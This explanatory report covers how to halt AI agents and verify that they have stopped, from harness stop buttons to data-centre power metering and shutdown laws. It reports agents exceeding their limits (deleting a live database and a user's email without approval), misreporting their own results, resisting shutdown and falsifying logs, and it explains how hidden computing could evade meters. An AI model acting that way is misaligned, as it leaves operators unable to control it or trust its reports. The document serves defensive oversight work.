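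In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the mail provider's server. Similarly, the limit switch in a valve's gearbox can turn while the valve stays open. It is easy to make the same mistake with passwords, because deleting a password from the agent's computer leaves it valid everywhere else.

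A false report can also discourage someone from using an override that works. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost if he had believed the agent.

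Neither source measures how often agents are wrong about the results of their own actions. Shapira and colleagues picked their cases to illustrate kinds of failure, and Lemkin's is a single public account. But they show that an agent can report success when it has failed and failure when it has succeeded, so an operator should check both kinds of report.

In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to use a method that does not need the agent's cooperation. Such resistance is rare in public records. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and analyzed 1,213 of them. Only two of those involved a system that resisted a stop, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. But half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, and only 120 involved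 systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, so the count is a poor guide to today's agents.

### Typed requests to stop

A typed "stop" is a manual override that depends on the agent itself to work. The harness has to receive the message and pass it to the model, and the model has to produce text that ends the work. Some harnesses hold a new message until the current series of tool calls is over.

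In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on the social network X how this channel had failed. Yue had connected an agent to an email inbox using OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers, and had told the agent to suggest messages for deletion and wait for approval. The agent started deleting messages without approval. Yue sent several requests to stop from a phone, but the deletions continued until Yue ran to the computer and ended them there.

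This is Yue's own account, with screenshots that show what each side wrote in the chat but not what the harness was doing in between. Yue said the inbox was so large that the software shortened its record and lost the instruction to wait. That would explain why the deletions began, but not why the later requests failed, and it is unclear whether the model received those requests in time.

The override that worked acted on the computer and did not rely on the model to carry it out, but it was slow. If an agent deletes one message a second and the walk to the computer takes two minutes, it will delete 120 messages in that time. A stop button that the harness or the operating system handles directly would be better, with remote access through an account that the agent cannot use.

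Speed matters even more when people rely on monitoring to tell them something is wrong. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew on public industry documents to model an AI company that uses coding agents internally. One gap they identify is between a 30-minute monitoring delay and the pace at which agents act. An agent that takes one action every five seconds will take 360 in that time, and even a stop button that works instantly cannot reverse them.

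### Where to halt an agent

Perez lists six places to halt an agentic system: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors they use, and the power supply. Different firms often control these, and a halt at one can leave the others running. If the model's provider stops answering requests, the agent's program may still carry out tool calls the model has already issued. If the agent's owner shuts down the server running that program, the program can start again on another server. Cutting the power can destroy logs investigators need.

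For most owners, the server that runs the harness is the practical place to start, because they can reach it without asking anyone. Power and cooling measurements can help show that a whole data centre is idle, but one agent's effect on them is usually far too small to detect.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes two designs for stopping an agent and confirming that it has stopped. In the first, coordinated shutdown, everything an agent starts or delegates is recorded where the agent cannot change it. A shutdown controller uses these records to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. In the second, an independent verifier then checks whether the work has ended. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter the verifier's criteria or records.

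A fairly simple program can do the verifier's job, because checking whether a process is running is much easier than doing the process's work. Lu wrote the designs for laboratories that test AI systems, and the article includes no measurements of how well the designs perform. A laboratory owns most of what its agents can reach, but a business whose agent uses five outside services will depend on those services for part of the evidence that the agent has stopped.

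### The stop check

The two designs suggest an order of work for someone who has to stop an agent now:

1. Halt the agent from outside. Pause its program, or the whole server, from an account that the agent cannot use, and block its outgoing connections.
2. List what the agent started. This includes child processes (programs that it launched), tasks waiting in queues and work that it passed to other agents. Take the list from the operating system, the queues and the protected records. The agent's own list is only a source of extra leads.
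3. Cancel schedules, along with any saved instructions or settings that could start the work again.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning its passwords, keys and access tokens, at the service that issued them.
5. Inspect network traffic as recorded by equipment that the agent cannot alter, such as a separate firewall.
6. Watch for restarts, for longer than the longest gap between scheduled jobs.

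Lu points out that a program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so halting the agent would trigger the task. If the records show such a trigger, the operator should disable it before halting the agent. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

Often nobody knows whether such a trigger exists, and searching for one gives the agent more time to do harm. Blocking outgoing connections in step 1 limits the danger, because any task that then starts on the server cannot reach anything outside it. The block has to be on equipment outside the server, or a program on the server might remove it.

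Pausing a server is usually better than deleting it, because a paused server keeps its memory and logs and leaves half-finished work in a known condition. The Polish heating plant lost its memory and logs when its staff reset the controllers. But a paused program resumes where it left off, so the operator must end it before anyone restarts the server.

The verifier's checks come after the halt. If the agent is doing harm, nobody should wait for a complete list of its jobs before pausing it.

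### An agent with three jobs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent runs on a rented server and has started three jobs. A copying program on the same server transfers the records. An hourly job in the cloud provider's scheduler deletes old records once a copy exists. A second agent, run by a mailing company, writes to customers about their new accounts.

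At 14:10 customers complain that the messages greet them by the wrong names. The operator types "stop", and the agent replies that it has stopped all tasks. At 14:12 the operator pauses the server from the cloud provider's control panel and blocks its connections. This stops the agent and the copying program but does not affect the other two jobs.

| Job | Effect of pausing the server | What stops it | Evidence from outside the agent |
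|---|---|---|---|
| Copying program | Halts until someone restarts the server | Ending the program before any restart | The new database's own log shows no new records |
| Hourly deletion | None. The next run is at 15:00 | Removing the entry from the scheduler and cancelling any run in progress | The number of old records is the same at 14:59 and 15:10 |
| Second agent | None | The mailing company halts it, and the shop revokes its access to the customer list | The mailing company's outgoing mail server shows no new messages |

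The deletion job is the most dangerous of the three. Wrong names suggest that the copies are faulty, so the old records may be the only good ones. If the operator had accepted the agent's reply, the job would have started deleting more of them 50 minutes later.

The first agent had given the second a copy of its key to the customer list, so erasing the key from the paused server would leave the second agent's copy working. The shop has to revoke the key at the database that issued it. Even then, some systems issue temporary tokens that other services accept until they expire, without another check with the issuer. If the tokens last an hour and the shop revokes the key at 14:20, a token issued a minute earlier could work until 15:19. To prevent its use, the shop can also block the mailing company's connection to the customer list.

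The operator can test the revocation by using the old key on a separate computer to make a harmless request, such as reading one record. The database should refuse it. A mistyped address could also cause a refusal, so the operator can repeat the request with a valid key, which should succeed.

Refused requests are also useful evidence later. If something tries to use the revoked key at 16:00, a job is still running somewhere and the list from step 2 was incomplete. The shop should therefore keep a record of the key and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

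Confirming that the agent has stopped does not retract the messages that customers have already received. Lu and Perez both make this point about outside effects in general. The shop may have to send corrections, preferably without using the same agent.

### How quiet is quiet enough

A quiet network can mean that everything has stopped or that a job is waiting to run. If the operator had watched the database for ten minutes from 14:20, they would have seen no deletions even with the hourly job still in place. A ten-minute watch that begins at a random time has a 1 in 6 chance of catching a brief hourly job and a 1 in 144 chance of catching a brief daily one. The operator therefore needs the list of schedules to decide how long to watch. If they don't trust the list, they should keep the key revoked and the connections blocked for days or weeks.

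Incomplete records become a bigger problem as agents start more jobs. If each job has a 5% chance of being missing from the records, the chance that at least one is missing is about 14% with three jobs and about 87% with 40. An operator stopping a large group of agents should therefore expect the records to be incomplete, and should revoke credentials and block connections for the whole group before working through individual jobs. Lu accepts that when records are poor, a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated tasks too.

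A company can rehearse the check with a harmless agent. The person running the rehearsal plants one unrecorded job, such as a program that writes the time to a file every 20 minutes, and sees whether the verifier finds it. The result does not depend on how the agent behaves, which helps because an agent may recognise a test. As with valves, a few successful rehearsals do not rule out a substantial failure rate.

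Before the shop can resume the transfer, it has to check whatever the agent will reuse. The agent may have saved a note to continue the transfer, and a new agent that reads the note could recreate all three jobs.

### When nobody knows whose agent it is

The stop check works only if someone knows which agent to stop. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later.

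A company under attack can block the traffic that reaches it, but its own logs will then show only that the activity has stopped arriving, not whether the agents have stopped or moved on to another target. Only the agents' operator can carry out steps 1 to 3, and an hourly job that nobody cancels will run 96 times in four days.

Keeping records of which agent used which network address, and when, should shorten such a delay if the agents cannot access those records. The company also needs someone who answers outside reports and has the authority to halt an agent. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they examined name nobody to carry out a decision to pause or restrict AI systems. The companies may have such people without saying so publicly, but an outsider trying to report a runaway agent would not know whom to call.

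Governments face the same difficulty. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an explainer for policymakers, lists questions to answer before anyone orders a shutdown, including where the incident is coming from, who controls the means of stopping it, how to contact them, and how to verify the result.

### What the rules accept as proof

Few rules address that last question. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything. Three of them provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four act on a service or its use, for example by suspending it.

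Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, but for the shop's agent, that state would have to cover the half-copied records and the deletion job as well as the agent itself.

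Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure that they meet requirements including those in Article 14. A provider should therefore have tried the stop function before selling the system, though for most kinds of high-risk system the provider assesses its own compliance. Perez finds that the Act requires the companies involved to notify one another and the authorities about risks and incidents, but does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

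Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company that relies on the article should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

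Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. Perez does not describe either law as requiring proof afterwards that the system has stopped.

The strongest requirement for proof is in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July and that has not become law. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit,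 telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

That is outside confirmation, but its value would depend on the method. If the Secretary relied on telemetry (readings that a system sends about itself) from the company's own software, the check could repeat the company's error. An inspector with access to the cloud provider's records would have better evidence. The bill does not mention scheduled jobs or work that an agent has passed to others, so a company might truthfully confirm that its model had stopped while the agent's jobs continued elsewhere.

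The bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) does not require companies to test their shutdown capability in advance. The office of Congressman Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, complains in the announcement that no current rule makes developers maintain a functioning ability to intervene. Without tests, a company could wrongly believe that it had this ability. The bill would also excuse a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. A company that first discovered a broken shutdown mechanism during an emergency might therefore escape a penalty. The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and it is unclear whether this exclusion would cover an agent that escaped from a test.

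California has moved in the other direction, towards proof in advance. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order called for recommendations, and companies did not have to prove anything at that stage. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), a statement from the governor's office, lists an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models among the proposals under consideration.

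The recommendations, which still need legislation, followed on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a news report in the Lost Coast Outpost.

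| Text | Status | Test in advance | Proof after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, with staggered dates | Yes, through Article 9, mostly by the provider itself | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | None | The company confirms and the government verifies |
| California's September order | Call for recommendations | None | None |
| California's November recommendations | Proposals | Developers demonstrate a shutdown | None announced |

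A demonstration would be a form of proof test, and its value would depend on what the company had to show. Switching off a model that is only answering questions is much easier than stopping an agent with jobs running at three other firms. Under Microsoft's voluntary Responsible AI Standard of 2022, as Perez describes it, developers must state how long it takes to turn a feature off at every point where people use it. An inspector could compare that figure with the time measured in the demonstration.

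Some evidence suggests that agents need such tests more than other AI systems do. In Perez's incidents, when a system could in principle have been stopped but nobody had the means to stop it, people usually lacked the legal authority. For agentic systems, they lacked the technology in 30 of 35 cases. This evidence is thin, because 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Perez also considers the ratings of each system's autonomy the least reliable part of the data. Even so, legal power to order a stop is of little use if the agent's owner has no way to stop it.

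Outside confirmation also requires an independent inspector. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The November recommendations suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. Auditors would then have one less reason to take a company's word that its agent has stopped.

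## Checking an AI data centre shutdown from outside the machines

An auditor who doubts a company's claim that it has shut down an AI system can inspect the data centre. AI models run on specialised chips, which draw electricity and give off heat when they compute, whatever the software reports. The chips sit in servers, the servers in cabinets called racks, and the racks in rows that share a power feed. An outsider can take measurements at each level without relying on the computers' own reports.

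Most published work on such measurements is about checking that a running data centre is doing only permitted work, which governments would want to know if they had agreed to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed ways to do this and found that most would need years of research first. A shutdown is easier to check, because any computing at a site that is supposed to be off is a violation.

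### What an outsider can observe

| What to observe | What it can show | Speed | Who could falsify it | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the grid connection | How much power the site takes from the grid | Seconds | Anyone who controls the meter. The operator can also switch to generators | In daily use for billing |
| Electricity at the row or rack | Whether those servers are drawing power | Seconds | Anyone who controls the meters or runs a second cable past them | Ordinary equipment, but apparently untried as proof of an AI shutdown |
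| Heat in the cooling water | How much power is turning into heat, whatever its source | Minutes to hours | Anyone who controls the sensors or sends the heat out another way | Ordinary equipment, but apparently untried for this purpose |
| Network traffic at physical taps | Whether data is crossing the tapped cables | Seconds | Anyone with an untapped cable or a radio link | Taps are ordinary equipment. Their use to verify AI agreements is a proposal |
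| Cameras | Whether anyone has moved or reconnected equipment | Immediate | Anyone who can replay old footage | Could start now, with access |
| Inspection | Which breakers are open and which chips are present | Hours | Staff who mislead the inspector or hide a room | Could start now, with access |

Measuring heat is a useful check on electricity use because almost all the power a server uses ends up as heat. Carrying away 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2,400 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. After a shutdown, 500 kilowatts of hidden computing would warm that flow by only 0.05°C, too little for an ordinary thermometer to detect. If staff turn the pumps down to 24 litres a second, the same 500 kilowatts will warm the water by 5°C. The inspector has to let the building cool before measuring, since warm pipes and walls can cause a false alarm.

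A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, for example by splitting off some of the light in an optical fibre. If there were no traffic on any outgoing cable, the site would not be sending data to anyone, but its servers could still be computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) classes taps among the methods that require trusting the operator's hardware or staff. An inspector who installs the tap and the recorder avoids part of that problem, but still needs to know where all the cables run.

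Cameras and inspections are the methods closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips and set up cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring its highest readiness rating, meaning no technological hurdle remains. But a chip looks much the same on camera whether or not it is running, so for a shutdown it would be better to point the cameras at the open breakers and the doors.

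An inspector can also clamp a current meter around the power cables of racks picked at random. Suppose 10 racks out of 2,000 are secretly running. Checking 100 racks gives only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the inspector must check about 520, which takes almost nine hours at one a minute. Reading permanent meters on every rack would be much faster.

### Fifty servers behind a 100-megawatt meter

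Suppose a site's servers draw 100 megawatts at full load and the site meter's uncertainty is 0.5% of full scale. The uncertainty is then 500 kilowatts, however little power the site is drawing. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, 50 servers, with 400 chips in total, could keep running within the meter's margin of error.

Fifty of the site's 10,000 servers are far too few to train a large model quickly, but running a finished model takes much less computing. If one copy fits on one server, 50 copies could keep working after the shutdown.

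The next table divides the same site into 100 rows of 20 racks, with five servers in each rack, and gives every meter the same 0.5% uncertainty.

| Place of the meters | Meters needed | Full scale of each | Uncertainty of each | What could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 1 | 100 megawatts | 500 kilowatts | 50 servers at full power |
| Row | 100 | 1 megawatt | 5 kilowatts | One server per row, slowed to half power |
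| Rack | 2,000 | 50 kilowatts | 0.25 kilowatts | No working server |

The uncertainties still add up to 500 kilowatts in every line. Using meters that each cover less equipment helps because it splits that margin into portions too small to use. An operator could run one slowed server in each of 100 rows, but a margin of 250 watts is probably too small even to keep an eight-chip server switched on.

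A more accurate site meter would not work as well as rack meters, because a site with its servers off still uses power for lights, pumps and security equipment. If the staff estimate this at 3 megawatts and could be wrong by 10%, that adds 300 kilowatts of uncertainty, equivalent to 30 servers, even with a perfect meter. Rack meters avoid this uncertainty because the lights and pumps are on other circuits.

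The order should also require the servers to be off, not just idle. If each idle server draws 1 kilowatt, the idle site draws 10 megawatts, and a 10% error in that estimate could hide 100 working servers.

### What power readings reveal about the work

Suppose the inspector finds 200 kilowatts of unexplained power use. The reading would be the same whether 20 servers were running the model that was supposed to stop or the company's payroll.

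Faster power measurements can show what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, which builds or changes a model, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results. Inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests, is less regular. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises earlier measurements made in cloud data centres, from single chips to rows of racks. In those measurements, training left about 3% of the available power unused at its synchronised peaks, compared with about 21% for inference.

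Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training from a single power meter for the whole site. Each round of training lasts about a second, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, and the researchers' software tracks the drift. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without training. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second.

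Of eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per round defeated the software, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests of real training, an operator hiding the rhythm needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

All the power readings in this study came from a simulation, in which the hidden training run used 90% of the site's peak computing power. The software was supposed to ignore four small background training runs that each used 1.25%. Fifty servers at the 100-megawatt site would account for only 0.5%, so the method might catch a company that secretly continued a very large training run, but it offers little help in finding a few dozen servers.

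*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a newer experiment that used real measurements, but of only one chip. A coil clamped around a power cable of a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI, recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned what the current looked like during permitted work (here, inference and idling) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. Earlier methods learned from examples of training instead, and their detection rate fell as low as 43% when the training was disguised in a way those examples did not include.

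Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but across the 80,000 chips at the 100-megawatt site it would produce about 9,000 false alarms an hour. A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, but even one a hundred times lower would leave inspectors with about 90 false alarms an hour. The coil also responds only to changing current, so it can help identify work but cannot measure how much power a chip uses.

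Scher and Thiergart expected that computing work would be hard to classify from power readings when the operator is a government trying to cheat. Barnett and colleagues later gave their top readiness rating to data centre monitoring, including classification from outside measurements. That rating looks generous for classification, since the newer evidence comes from one real chip and one simulated site.

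Very detailed power traces can sometimes distinguish one model from another. *Energon* (2025) found distinct patterns for models that differed in their number of layers and other aspects of their structure. But two versions of one model can have the same structure and differ only in their stored numbers, so a dangerous version might leave almost the same trace as a harmless one. Someone has to examine the software or the stored model to establish which model is running.

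### When the grid meter reads zero

A data centre can stop drawing power from the grid while its servers keep running. *Incident Review*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes a case from 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, causing six very short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Nearby data centres responded by moving about 1,500 megawatts of load to their backup supplies.

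When the voltage dips, batteries immediately take over and power the servers until generators have started. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Many data centres also count the dips, and after three within a minute they stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, also describes this practice. In the 2024 event, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

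A larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in northern Virginia. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the grid operator PJM, puts the total load transferred at about 3,800 megawatts. According to the local utility's preliminary findings, a cable came loose on a transmission line at 7:56 a.m. Data centres moved 2,970 megawatts to backup power. The sudden loss of load raised the grid voltage, which led other sites to move another 1,099 megawatts. These two figures add up to slightly more than Wharton's total. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM lists a third event, of about 1,500 megawatts, on 17 February 2025.

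The equipment in these data centres would probably respond in much the same way to a deliberate power cut, although nobody was trying to shut them down in this case. At a site that had moved all its load to backup power, the grid meter would have read zero while the servers kept working. The 2026 event also shows that disconnecting many large sites at once is dangerous, because the jump in voltage can cause neighbouring sites to disconnect too.

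Backup power lasts much longer if the operator uses it for only a few servers. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100,000-litre tank would run the whole 100-megawatt site for about four hours, or 50 servers for about a month. Batteries that could run the whole site for five minutes could run those 50 servers for about 17 hours, if the wiring let the servers draw all the stored energy.

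Some sites also have their own power stations. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion of one AI site. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) covers plans for large sites that would not depend on the grid at all. Such sites might have no grid meter to read.

A data centre can also draw little power from the grid for an innocent reason, such as running on backup generators. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to do this during a heatwave in July 2026.

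The meters therefore belong after every source of power:

grid or generator → batteries → row meter → rack meter → servers

Some data centres put small batteries inside the racks. A meter on the cable into such a rack can read zero while the servers run on the battery, so the meter has to go between the battery and the servers. Opening and locking breakers at the same point would cut the servers off from the grid, the generators and the batteries. Heat sensors are a good second check, because servers warm the cooling water as much on diesel power as on grid power.

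### Cutting the supply by law

Neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published in October. If the companies did not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. The paper calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop", partly because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events.

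Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs:

1. The developer, or the company using the system, detects the problem.
2. The developer or the cloud provider disconnects the system from networks and revokes its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities force network companies to disconnect it.
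6. A utility or the government cuts the grid supply.

In one example, a medium-sized firm runs an AI agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A power meter would not expose the break-ins either, because busy servers are normal in a data centre. After an order to stop, though, a meter on the firm's racks could show whether they were still running, even if the logs were false.

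In a shared building, a grid cut would also hit every other customer whose backup power failed. The data centre's operator could switch off the firm's racks alone, downstream of the batteries and generators. A shutdown by the operator (rung 4) is therefore more precise than a grid cut (rung 6) and more likely to stop the machines, if the operator is willing and reachable. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it would take time.

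The delay matters because an agent might copy itself elsewhere before the power goes off, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out. If the model's files take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send them out in about 13 minutes, and a court is unlikely to act that fast.

Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for training with chips elsewhere. At 10 megabits a second, the outside connection could carry about a million characters of text a second, but sending a terabyte would take more than nine days. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough to build this. The limit has to be in place before the emergency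 and cover every connection. Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed network path could make a disconnection fail.

### Meters and building controls are computers too

Many meters and cooling controls report over a network, so an intruder or a dishonest operator could falsify their reports too. Colgan and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI agent could compromise the computers that would carry out the shutdown. If one building-management system collects the readings from the rack meters, cooling pipes and generators, all three sets of readings can be wrong at once.

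One safeguard is to give the inspector sealed electricity meters with their own memory. Utilities already seal billing meters, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened one. Someone could still run a second cable around the meter without breaking the seal, so the inspector has to check the wiring too. The meters should send their readings over a separate network, preferably through one-way links.

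People can also read the meters in person. At 30 seconds a meter, one person could read all 100 row meters in 50 minutes, but the 2,000 rack meters would take almost 17 hours. Reading every row meter and a random sample of rack meters is a reasonable compromise.

The metered power entering the building, including power from the generators and batteries, must also equal the power going to the rows, the cooling and everything else. If 3.4 megawatts go in and the other meters account for only 3 megawatts, 400 kilowatts are unaccounted for. To hide 40 servers, someone would have to falsify meters at several points, as well as the heat readings.

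An inspector can test a rack meter by plugging a 10-kilowatt heater into the circuit it measures. The reading should rise by 10 kilowatts and fall again when the heater goes off. If the inspector chooses the moment at random, a replayed reading will probably fail the test. The test also reveals a dead meter, just as trying a voltage tester on a known live source reveals a dead tester.

Kimpson's experiment shows why the test should resemble what the inspector is looking for. An operator could secretly run some training while the inspector is recording examples of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the software detected none of one kind of hidden training. It still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training did not expose the problem.

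A shutdown check is less vulnerable to this trick because the inspector can record what "off" looks like while the breakers are open and locked, when the operator can't run anything.

The parts of this defence are ordinary equipment, but nobody appears to have tested them together at an AI data centre against people trying to cheat. Kimpson's study assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator does not control the site meter. Nobody knows whether seals and separate networks could protect the probe and meter for years against a government with a strong reason to cheat.

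### Copies running elsewhere

Even the best meter can show only that one building has stopped. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown.

Small doubts about individual sites add up. If ten inspected sites each have an independent 5% chance of still running a copy of the AI, the chance that at least one is running a copy is about 40%. This estimate excludes any site that nobody knows about.

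Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips, because few companies make them and secret data centres may be hard to find. Barnett and colleagues consider it already feasible to track shipments from manufacturers and distributors. They give a low rating to chips that could prove their own location, because that technology has no working prototypes.

Chips could also be built to stop by default. In Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests chips that need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. A copy of an AI system on such a chip would stop when the messages did, even if nobody knew where it was. The idea remains a proposal, and it would not affect chips already in use. Somebody would also have to protect the messages from forgery and make sure that a broken transmitter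 did not stop hospital computers.

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND tells Hall that a worldwide shutdown is almost impossible, but that local ones may be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far. This is a good reason to learn how to verify a shutdown at one site, and to cut the network connections before the power so that there are fewer other sites to search.

### Trade secrets

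Companies have good reason to object to outside meters. *Energon*'s results suggest that a competitor with detailed power traces could learn something about a model's structure. Even coarse power readings reveal how busy a site is, and network taps could reveal how much data its customers send.

Much of this detail is unnecessary for confirming a shutdown. Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings a second because the rhythm of training repeats about once a second. A shutdown meter could report an average once a minute, which would blur that rhythm, or report only whether a rack was drawing more than 500 watts. While a site was running normally, the answer would almost always be "yes", so a competitor would learn very little from it.

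The meter could keep its detailed readings under seal, which inspectors would open only in a dispute. Both sides would need to examine the design beforehand. The company would check that the meter did not send out more than agreed, and the inspectors would check that it could not report "off" for a running rack. Such a meter would be simple to build, but nobody seems to have published a test of one against both a cheating operator and a spying inspector.
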